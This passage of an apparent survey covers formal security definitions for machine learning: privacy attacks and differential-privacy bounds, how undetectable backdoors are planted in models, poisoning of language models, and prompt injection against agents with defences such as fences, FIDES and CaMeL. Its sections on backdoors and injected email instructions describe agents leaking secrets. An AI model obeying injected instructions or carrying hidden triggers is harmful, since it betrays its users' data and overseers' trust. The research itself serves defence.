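*DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) solves the scoring problem differently, in a game about published statistics. Before computing the statistics, the defender replaces everyone's sensitive value with a random one. The rest of a person's record then can't help an attacker guess the sensitive value, so any success above chance must come from the statistics. On US Census data, the paper's attack reached a true-positive rate of 14% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The game doesn't measure how often a real attacker would be right, because a real attacker could also use the correlations that the defender removed.

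For reconstruction, Salem and colleagues use a definition by Balle and colleagues. A training process is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if, for every choice of the other records, no adversary has a probability greater than γ of producing a record within error η of the missing one. The definition also fixes a prior, which describes what the adversary believes about the missing record before seeing the model. The prior is needed to interpret γ because it determines how well the adversary could do by guessing. A 1% chance of success is a hundred times better than guessing for a random four-digit PIN, but far worse than guessing for a coin flip.

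### Reductions and separations

A reduction converts any adversary for one game into an adversary for another. Game 1 reduces to game 2 if, for some constant c > 0, every adversary A in game 2 can be turned into an adversary B in game 1 with

advantage of B ≥ c · advantage of A.

It follows that if no adversary has an advantage above p in game 1, none has an advantage above p/c in game 2.

For example, anyone with a membership attack can use it to play the distinguishability game. The player draws n − 1 records at random from D, then two more, z₀ and z₁. The challenger trains on the n − 1 records plus either z₀ or z₁. The player then gives the model and z₀ to the membership attack. z₀ is a training record if the challenger used it, and a new draw from D otherwise. These are the same two cases as in the membership game, so the player's advantage equals the attack's and c is 1. A training method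 that keeps every distinguisher's advantage below 0.1 therefore also keeps every membership attack's advantage below 0.1.

Other reductions lose more of the attack's advantage. To infer an attribute with m possible values, an adversary can pick a value at random, complete the record with it and run a membership attack to check whether the result was in the training data. This gives 1/m of the membership attack's advantage. The same method reconstructs whole records, but m is then the number of possible records. For records of 20 yes-or-no answers, m is about a million, so a membership advantage of 0.5 becomes a reconstruction advantage of about 0.0000005. Salem and colleagues warn that a reduction with such a small constant can mislead.

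A separation is an example that is safe in one game and unsafe in another, which shows that no general reduction exists. Suppose each of n training records is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the "model" is the sum of the records. In the membership game, the adversary's advantage is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 for 10,000 records, because one record hardly affects the sum. But in the reconstruction game, the adversary knows the other 9,999 records and can subtract them from the sum to get the missing record exactly.

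This happens because the reconstruction adversary knows far more than the membership adversary. With equal knowledge, recovering a record should be harder than recognising it. If a membership adversary also knows the other records and has to decide which of two candidates completed the dataset, a reconstruction attack that succeeds with probability γ gives it an advantage of at least 2γ − 1. A claim that a model "resists membership inference" is therefore incomplete without a statement of what the adversary knows.

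Property inference is separate from the other goals. In the same example, the sum reveals almost nothing about any single record to an adversary who doesn't know the rest, but dividing it by n gives a good estimate of the proportion of ones in the population. Adding enough noise to hide one record hardly affects this estimate when n is large. For the other four goals, Salem and colleagues show that protection against a distinguisher implies protection against membership and attribute inference, and against reconstruction under some conditions on the prior and the attack's success rate.

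### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the distinguishability game. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record and every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ R] + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, changing one record can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. The δ allows a small probability of failure, and developers usually set it below 1/n. When δ is 0, the guarantee is called pure.

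The definition leads directly to a limit on the adversary. Let R be the set of models that make the adversary say "member". The two probabilities are then the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR), so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. The same argument for models that make the adversary say "non-member" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and solving for TPR − FPR gives

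advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, proved this bound for an adversary who knows all the other records, and then for the game of Yeom and colleagues. It replaced two looser ones: e^ε − 1, from Yeom and colleagues, and 1 − e^(−ε), from Erlingsson and colleagues. For pure differential privacy, the three bounds compare as follows:

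| ε | Yeom and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 2 | no limit | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10 | no limit | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

At ε = 1, the adversary's advantage is at most about 0.46, so the adversary is right at most 73% of the time. The guarantee also limits attacks that pick out only a few people with confidence. By the first inequality, an adversary who wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000 can flag at most 2.7 members in 1,000.

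At ε = 10, the bound permits almost perfect attacks, although values up to 10 are common in deep learning. In experiments, attacks have generally been much weaker than the bound allows, and some researchers have proposed choosing ε based on the measured success of known attacks. The privacy claim would then rest on evidence about attacks that someone has tried, rather than on a guarantee against every adversary.

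### Noisy gradient training

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, a noisy version of ordinary gradient training. In each round, the algorithm:

1. selects a random batch, including each record with probability q;
2. computes each record's gradient, the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that record;
3. shortens any gradient longer than a limit C;
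4. adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate; and
5. divides the noisy sum by a batch size and updates the weights.

Shortening the gradients limits how much one record can change the sum, and the noise hides a change of that size. The developer calculates the privacy loss of one round and combines the losses over all rounds to get ε and δ. Google trained the language model VaultGemma with differential privacy.

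The guarantee holds only if the game in the proof matches the program. Wang, Cui and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) that many proofs leave out step 5. These proofs compare a dataset of N records with one of N + 1. Many programs divide by the expected batch size, which is Nq for the smaller dataset and (N + 1)q for the larger, so the extra record makes the noise slightly smaller. With 1,000 records the difference is about 0.1%, too small to notice in one weight. But an adversary who knows the gradients can measure the noise across all the weights, and a rough calculation suggests that half a million weights would be enough to detect the difference.

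The true guarantee therefore weakens as the model grows, whereas the claimed one doesn't depend on its size. In one comparison at a false-negative rate of 50%, the claimed guarantee implied a false-positive rate above 40%, but the corrected one allowed a rate below 20%. Wang and colleagues also tested four published training methods, three of which use Meta's Opacus library, and measured more leakage than the claimed guarantees permit. They used small datasets because tight tests at realistic sizes require too much computation, so the size of the effect in large training runs remains unclear. The problem doesn't arise if neighbouring datasets are defined by replacing one record with another, because N stays the same and dividing both sums by the same Nq reveals nothing.

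### Bounds on reconstruction

An ε doesn't directly answer the question a patient might ask, which is how likely an attacker is to learn a diagnosis. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove one bound for all three risks in the title. Their adversary knows every record except one and has a prior over the missing record. Let f(α) be the lowest false-negative rate that the privacy guarantee allows a membership adversary with false-positive rate α. Then

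Pr[success] ≤ 1 − f(baseline),

where the baseline is the adversary's best chance of success without the model. In other words, the attack can't succeed more often than the best membership attack whose false-positive rate equals the baseline. With pure differential privacy at ε = 1, an adversary with a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a record can raise it to at most 2.7 in 10,000.

Kulynych and colleagues applied the bound to state-level data from the 2020 US Census, published with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Under a standard analysis, an attack could gain more than 99 percentage points over its baseline. An earlier, more detailed method by Balle and colleagues lowers this limit to 73 points, and the new bound lowers it to 52 for the worst baseline. For an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, the new bound is below 0.001 points. The published data are the same in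 every case, so most of the apparent risk came from loose bounds or from a baseline that doesn't fit the attacker.

A tighter calculation also lets developers use less noise. In a test with GPT-2, an older language model, Kulynych and colleagues limited the gain from reconstruction to 15 percentage points. The new bound met this limit with less noise, which raised accuracy at classifying the sentiment of texts from 52% to 70%. But an organisation that can choose the baseline could make an unsafe release look safe by reporting the risk from an attacker who knows almost nothing.

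These bounds limit what an adversary can recover from a private model. Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, ask when an adversary is certain to recover something. In their game, the adversary designs the data distribution and draws a list of N = n²/δ candidate records, where δ is now a small probability of error. The challenger trains on n records picked at random from the list, and the adversary runs a membership test on every candidate.

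Suppose n is 1,000 and δ is 0.01, so the list has 100 million candidates. A test with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them, far more than the 1,000 training records. The theorem requires a rate of about δ²/n², or 1 in 10 billion, which gives an expected 0.01 false alarms over the whole list. If the test also recognises half the training records, the adversary recovers about 500 of them and probably no other candidates.

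Levi and Dagan then apply the reduction to stochastic convex optimisation, a class of learning problems in which any local minimum of the error is also a global minimum. They prove that for any algorithm that learns accurately on every distribution from close to the minimum number of examples needed, there is some distribution on which an adversary can efficiently recover a constant fraction of the training set. The theorem covers high-dimensional problems, and they construct the distribution to suit the attack. No algorithm for these problems can therefore be both accurate and safe on all data with so few examples, but the theorem doesn't imply that an attacker could do the same to a hospital's model.

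Membership tests for language models are far less precise than the theorem requires. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, the openings of 1,000 passages from its training data. They generated 20 continuations of each opening and used a score to choose one. With the best generation method, choosing the continuation that the model rated most likely gave the exact original text for 50.7% of the passages. Some scores from specialised membership attacks did only slightly better, and others did worse.

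### Auditing a guarantee

An auditor can check a claimed ε by playing the distinguishability game against the real training program. The auditor trains many models, half of them with a chosen record and half without it, and uses an attack to guess which are which. From the results, the auditor calculates upper confidence limits α for the false-positive rate and β for the false-negative rate. Rearranging the inequalities above shows that the true ε is at least

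max( ln((1 − δ − β)/α), ln((1 − δ − α)/β) ).

If α is 5%, β is 40% and δ is negligible, ε is at least ln(0.60/0.05), or about 2.5. A developer who claimed ε = 2 has made a mistake in the proof or the program. A bound below the claimed ε is harder to interpret, because the guarantee may be sound or the attack may be weak.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes audits that come within 30% of the proved ε in a broad range of threat models. Researchers first came this close with an adversary who could completely control a record's gradient. Such results show that the proved ε cannot be lowered much for that adversary, but they leave open how much protection DP-SGD gives against weaker ones.

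Training thousands of models takes a lot of compute, so some auditors train only one. They create many test records, flip a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and then use the trained model to guess all the flips. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) improves this method by using the expected bell-curve shape of the scores. It reports lower bounds on ε up to twice as high as those of earlier one-run audits. Its method also detects programming errors that the earlier audits missed, such as doubling the number of training steps without recalculating the noise.

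The audits also need checking. An attack gives each model a score, and the auditor chooses the threshold above which to guess "member". *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) points out that some published audits try many thresholds and keep the one with the highest ε. This makes the stated confidence level wrong, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. In one recalculation, the largest valid bound was 74% smaller than the published one when the theoretical ε was 1, and 12% smaller when it was 10.

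### Records that depend on one another

The membership game assumes that members and non-members are drawn independently from the same distribution. Real datasets often violate this assumption, for example when all the members are patients of one hospital. Humphries and colleagues propose a game with several hospitals, each with its own distribution. The challenger trains a model on data from one hospital's patients. Members are drawn from this training set and non-members from a different hospital.

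In one experiment, researchers used a clustering algorithm to split census records into two dissimilar groups, then trained a network on 10,000 records from one group and used 10,000 from the other as non-members. Standard attacks, which had no special information about the groups, did far better than when the researchers mixed the two groups at random. Across the experiments with clustered data, some of the attacks perfectly distinguished members from non-members, even against models trained with differential privacy.

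This doesn't contradict the bound on advantage. Differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but here the adversary can use what the other records have in common. In an extreme case, every patient in a hospital has the same record. Replacing one hospital's data with another's then changes all n records, and the guarantee allows any outcome to become up to e^(nε) times as likely, which is effectively no protection when nε is large.

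In a case study, Salem and colleagues showed that this game combines two goals. They changed the game so that when the coin calls for a member, the challenger draws a new patient from the same hospital instead of a patient from the training set. Any success the adversary loses through this change came from recognising training records (membership inference), and any that remains came from working out which hospital supplied the data (property inference). The adversary's advantage in the original game is therefore at most the largest membership advantage for any one hospital plus the largest property-inference advantage for any pair of hospitals.

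Suppose a model reveals which hospital supplied its training data but nothing about individual patients. If each hospital's patients are easy to recognise, the adversary wins the mixed game every time. But the adversary would also call a patient of that hospital a "member" if the patient's record had never been used in training. Humphries and colleagues argue that their game is closer to a real attack, and an attacker who wants to identify members may not care where the information comes from. The defender needs to know the source, because more noise in DP-SGD reduces leakage about single records but doesn't reliably hide which hospital supplied the data.

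As a further simplification, the games usually give the adversary the exact distribution D and unlimited computing power. A limit proved under these assumptions also covers weaker adversaries, but an attack that succeeds in the game may fail for someone who has only a rough idea of the data. Salem and colleagues add that the games proceed one step at a time, so they don't easily fit federated learning, in which many parties train a model at the same time.

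A game also has to define what counts as a record. Kulynych and colleagues note that developers often protect single documents because they can't identify everything about one person in text from the internet, which may mention that person in many documents. Under pure differential privacy, a guarantee of ε = 1 per document becomes ε = 5 for someone who appears in five documents, and the limit on an adversary's advantage rises from 0.46 to 0.99.

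## Proofs about backdoored models and agents that read untrusted text

The definitions so far cover attackers who want one wrong answer or one leaked record. Other attackers want to control how a system behaves. A company that trains a model for a client may build in a secret way to change the model's answers, and a stranger may take over an assistant by sending it an email. Researchers define success for these attackers by comparing the system with a version that has not been attacked.

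### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that lets anyone who knows a secret alter the model's answers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's accuracy tests, but the company can tell a paying applicant which small details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves the loan.

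The definition has two parts. First, the backdoor has to work. A dishonest training algorithm produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. A second algorithm uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′, within a fixed distance γ, such that h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x). Second, h̃ has to look honest. If h is the classifier that the honest training algorithm would produce, the backdoor is undetectable when the difference

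|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible for every efficient test A. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, such as the length of a key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in n. If a challenger flips a coin to decide which classifier to hand over, this difference is the test's advantage in guessing the coin.

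Goldwasser and colleagues prove one theorem for testers with black-box access to the classifier and another for testers with white-box access. The black-box theorem uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier, which tests whether part of each input is a valid signature of the rest. If it is, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. With n-bit signatures, the attacker has to change at most n + 1 bits of an input to get the answer they want.

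This signature-based backdoor works for any training procedure, assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert). A tester without the key can't find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing other people's backdoored inputs doesn't help, because a signature for one message doesn't reveal how to sign another. But a tester who reads the weights may notice the signature checker.

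The white-box theorem covers a narrower class of models, random Fourier feature networks. These have one hidden layer with weights drawn from a normal distribution, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker instead draws the hidden weights from a distribution that contains a secret direction but that no efficient test can distinguish from the normal one. Adding the key to any input flips the sign of every hidden feature and so reverses the answer. The proof assumes, like much of post-quantum cryptography, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. This backdoor is easy to copy, since anyone who sees both an input x and its backdoored version x′ can subtract one from the other to get the key.

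The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a client could verify that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data and still receive a backdoored model. More training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent.

The white-box theorem also limits tests of robustness. Suppose a training algorithm of this kind always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples. An attacker could produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from these, but in which every input has an adversarial example. Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead of testing it, and it neutralises a backdoor whose changes to the input are small compared with the added noise. However, an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a backdoor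 that uses larger changes.

### Stronger backdoors on narrower terms

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box proofs need weights from a known random distribution, which clearly defines the tester's honest case. The weights of a pre-trained model have no known distribution. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks that the developer has obfuscated, meaning scrambled so that the weights don't reveal how the network works. The obfuscation this requires is still far too slow for practical use.

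The 2022 definition also doesn't require the key to give its holder any advantage over outsiders who lack it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for the random Fourier feature backdoor, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They therefore measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key holder can do with what an efficient outsider can do.

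Their own attacker has the opposite goal from the loan company's. Instead of making similar inputs produce different answers, the attacker wants different inputs to produce almost identical outputs, which could cause false matches in a recognition system. The backdoor strength is

(smallest output distance an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output distance with the key).

A value above 1 means the key gives its holder extra power. The theorem covers deep networks under three conditions: the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into m, the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the strength grows exponentially with n/m.

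This backdoor is undetectable in a different sense. Even a test with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which is small but not negligible. If the first layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, this limit is about 1%.

### A game about suspicious inputs

Even if nobody can tell whether a model has a backdoor, a defender might recognise an input that activates it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. Both players choose their functions from a class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

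1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from F.
2. The challenger draws a trigger x* at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that disagrees with f at x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The challenger flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender, who can read the function's full description, guesses which pair it is.

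The order of the first two steps matters. Suppose each function in F returns 1 on a single string and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose f to return 1 on the trigger and f* to return 1 on some other random string. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that returns 1 on a random string, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it had.

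With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 minus a constant times ε · VC(F), and never below one half. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to catch. The defender takes a sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, small enough that it probably contains none that the attacker altered, and uses the function's answers on them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. A mismatch between the prediction and the actual answer is evidence of a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote, so that an occasional bad sample doesn't decide the result. If VC(F) is 1,000 and ε is 1 in 10 million, each sample has about 2 million inputs, and a prediction from clean data is wrong at most 0.05% of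 the time.

An efficient defender can use the same method whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in F from examples. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, an even faster defence is to check only whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf. But if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can obfuscate f and f* so that the altered input doesn't stand out. The proof uses functions built for this purpose, so it doesn't show whether a backdoor can be hidden this well in a network produced by ordinary training.

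### Backdoors from poisoned labels

Many attacks install a backdoor in a language model by poisoning its training data with examples in which inputs that satisfy a secret rule get a response the attacker chose. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if the rule affects training only through the labels, it cannot be both easy to install and impossible for any efficient defender to work out. If training on m labelled examples gives a model that follows the rule, the training procedure has learned the rule from m examples. A defender with m examples of their own can run the same procedure and get the same result.

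Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. This is compatible with the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which are planted through the random numbers or directly in the weights. Under the theorem, the defender also has labelled examples of triggers, which may be hard to find in practice.

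*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can remove some backdoors without detecting them, using only queries to the model. For example, suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. Instead of querying the model at x, the defender can pick r at random, query at x + r and r, and subtract the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a random input, so it probably isn't a trigger. The method depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control, but few real tasks have a structure this simple.

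### Noninterference

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in content that a language model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The consequences are worst for agents, because they can act through software tools. Suppose Alice asks an agent to look up her account number and summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to add the account number to a web address and open it. If the agent does so, the owner of the website learns the number.

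The classical definition of security for such a system is noninterference, which requires that if two runs have the same attacker input and differ only in the secrets, the attacker sees the same thing in both. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows why this is too strict, using an assistant that answers meeting requests with its user's availability. The reply depends on private data, so the assistant violates noninterference even when it works as intended.

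One remedy is to write a policy listing what the agent may release, but someone has to write one for every task. Another is to call an agent insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction. An agent would then count as insecure even if the instruction was to send the user's availability, which the attacker could have learned with an honest meeting request.

### Relative security

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same restrictions on its tools, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. Let Obs(s, a) be what the attacker sees when the secrets are s and the attacker's input is a. An agent leaks the pair (s₁, s₂) if

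Obs(s₁, a) ≠ Obs(s₂, a) for some a.

The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent also leaks every pair that the agent leaks, possibly on a different input a.

In the Meeting Reply example, Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email doesn't request a meeting, but it contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. A genuine request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar, so the agent is relatively secure against this injection. In the Reset Code example, the agent also has access to a private reset code. The injected instruction asks for that too, and the agent obeys again. No email can make the reference agent send the code, so the injection gives the attacker a secret they couldn't otherwise have obtained, and the agent is insecure.

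The criterion can also accept a serious leak. Suppose an agent's task is to read a guess at a four-digit PIN and reply whether it is right, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as secure because, for any two PINs, the reference agent's reply to some guess would also tell them apart. Yet the attacker learns in one message what might otherwise take thousands of guesses. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which rejects this agent because the reference agent's input may depend on the attacker's actual input but not on the secrets.

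### The fence theorem

Dongol's agents follow a plan that a trusted planner fixes before the agent reads any untrusted content. A trusted monitor allows or denies every tool call. A fence is a rule that makes the monitor withdraw tools once the agent has read something untrusted. The fence theorem says that an agent with any plan is relatively secure under these conditions:

- At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call, and it never gives any of them back.
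- Each injection makes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so its timing can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's refusals.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.
- The run ends. The theorem extends to endless runs if the model can't go on obeying injections for ever.

The proof matches each run of the agent with a run of the reference agent. When the agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing, so the reference agent can wait. Every other step is the same in both runs. The theorem holds regardless of which text the model mistakes for an instruction.

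The monitor has to withdraw the sending tool before the agent reads the email. If it waits until the agent has read both the email and a secret, an injected call can send the secret before the tool is gone. Even if it withdraws the tool after the email but before the secret, an injected call can first send private data that the agent kept from an earlier session. An assistant that handles one email after another needs its tools back, and the monitor can safely return them only when the model starts a fresh session without the earlier emails.

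User approval lets an agent send messages after it has read untrusted content, but the protection depends on what the user approves. If the approval covers any one message, an injected call can use it up by sending private data, and the user's own reply is then blocked. If the approval covers only an exact message, an injected call can send only that message. An attacker who can observe when the reply is sent may still learn whether the private data is identical to the approved message.

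Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 small example agents. Ten are secure and nine leak. Whether the other six are secure depends on what the attacker can see, what an injection can change, or whether the model follows a warning. The last condition applies to spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text as text the model should not obey. The definition assumes a worst-case model, which can ignore any marking, so the agent leaks unless one adds the assumption that the model follows it.

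Most of the ten secure verdicts cover only the attacks in the example. One monitor, for instance, lets the agent fetch only a certain newsletter, which stops an injection meant to make the agent send a secret to the attacker's site. A different injection could make the agent fetch the newsletter only if a secret bit is 0, and an attacker who sees whether the agent sent the request would learn the bit.

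The proofs take about 31,600 lines in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every logical step. AI models helped write them. The check rules out errors in the reasoning, but the guarantee applies to a deployed agent only if the agent matches the formal model. For example, every tool call has to go through the monitor.

### What relative security leaves out

Dongol excludes hijacking, such as an injection that makes an agent delete its user's files without revealing anything. Dongol also excludes tools whose replies depend on the agent's request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. The ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the last one, is out of scope because it has no fixed plan, and so there is no reference agent to compare it with.

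A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't do anything either. For the same reason, the criterion doesn't count the loss when a fence stops an agent from sending a reply its user wanted, so usefulness has to be measured separately. Withdrawing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan itself sends a secret to the attacker, and an injection sends the same secret through another tool. If the monitor blocks only the tool in the plan, the reference agent no longer leaks the secret, so the injected leak now counts against the agent.

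### Tracking where data came from

FIDES and CaMeL, two defences from 2025, attach labels to data and check them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them.

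FIDES can then enforce two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. The first rule also covers hijacking. But in a simple agent, one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted, so the agent can't take any consequential action afterwards. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool without reading them. To summarise an email, the planning model calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools. If the plan depends on something in the email, the planning model can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, so that an injection can influence the plan by at most one bit.

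CaMeL separates the two models more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels before every tool call.

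Both defences depend on a choice of how much information flow to forbid. Costa and colleagues reject noninterference because it would in effect ban any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret. They settle for explicit secrecy, which stops secret data from being copied into a visible message but ignores what the agent's choice of action reveals. Dongol gives an example of such a leak. The plan sends the attacker 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer, and an injection makes that answer depend on private notes. Neither number is secret, so the label check allows the message, but the message reveals one bit of information about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, but Dongol didn't model it. In another example, a label check like CaMeL's blocks every leak but also blocks the honest reply that Alice wanted to send.

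Researchers have used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for agents, to measure how much a defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites CaMeL's original result, in which the agent completed 77% of tasks, against 84% without a defence. In later tests, *SecureClaw* (2026) found a much lower completion rate with an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when nobody was attacking it. With the paper's own defence, the agent completed 59. The adaptation may explain part of the difference from CaMeL's original result.

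*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found the same trade-off by switching CaMeL's label checks on and off. Without the checks, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. Turning them on stopped every attack but sharply reduced the number of completed tasks.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policies switched off, the extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. Such defenses can also greatly increase the number of tokens (units of text) that a model processes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, a design based on CaMeL added 1.88 times the undefended agent's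 tokens. One based on FIDES added 29.6 times, because it sent the full history back to the planning model at every step.

These defences rely on separating instructions from data, but some tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds in data. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When *The LLMbda Calculus* tested CaMeL without label checks, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for. The injected instructions succeeded even though the planning model never read them.

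## Experiments that turn a goal into an objective

Attackers and testers usually search for successful attacks by optimising a surrogate objective instead of the success condition. Researchers have tested how much the choice of surrogate matters by keeping the goal fixed and changing only the objective.

### Seven objectives for one goal

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, ran an early experiment of this kind on image classifiers. Their attacker has white-box access, picks a wrong class t, and wants the smallest change δ that makes the classifier C answer t:

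minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t,

with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Standard optimisers can't handle the condition on C directly, because the answer jumps from one class to another instead of changing gradually. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the classifier answers t, and minimised

D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ).

The constant c sets how much weight the search gives to fooling the classifier, compared with keeping the change small.

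Many functions could serve as f, and the paper compares seven. The best one uses logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, the function is

f(x′) = max( [max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ] − Z(x′)ₜ, 0 ).

The inner maximum is the highest score among the other classes, so f measures how far the target class's score is below it. Once the target's score is the highest, f is zero and the search only has to shrink the change. In their final attacks, Carlini and Wagner replaced the 0 with −κ, so the search continues until the target's score is higher than every other by κ. A larger κ produces pictures that the classifier mislabels with more confidence. They used such pictures to fool a second network they hadn't attacked directly.

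The table shows results for 1,000 random attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits, when the attacker has to make the classifier choose the wrong class that is hardest to reach for each picture. An attack counted only if it still worked after the pixels were rounded to values an image file can store.

| What the objective measures | Success rate | Mean length of successful changes |
|---|---|---|
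| Cross-entropy, the usual training loss | 100% | 7.76 |
| Gap between probabilities | 18% | 2.93 |
| Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 17% | 3.09 |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 24% | 3.55 |
| Rescaled logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 6.42 |
| Gap between logits | 100% | 6.03 |
| Gap between logits, smoothed | 100% | 6.20 |

A tester who used only the gap between probabilities would have found no attack on 82% of the pictures, although every picture had one. This objective had the smallest average change, but that average covers only its successes, which were probably on the easy pictures. When the attacker could aim for the easiest wrong class, this objective succeeded 80% of the time and needed an average change of 4.55, compared with 1.94 for the gap between logits.

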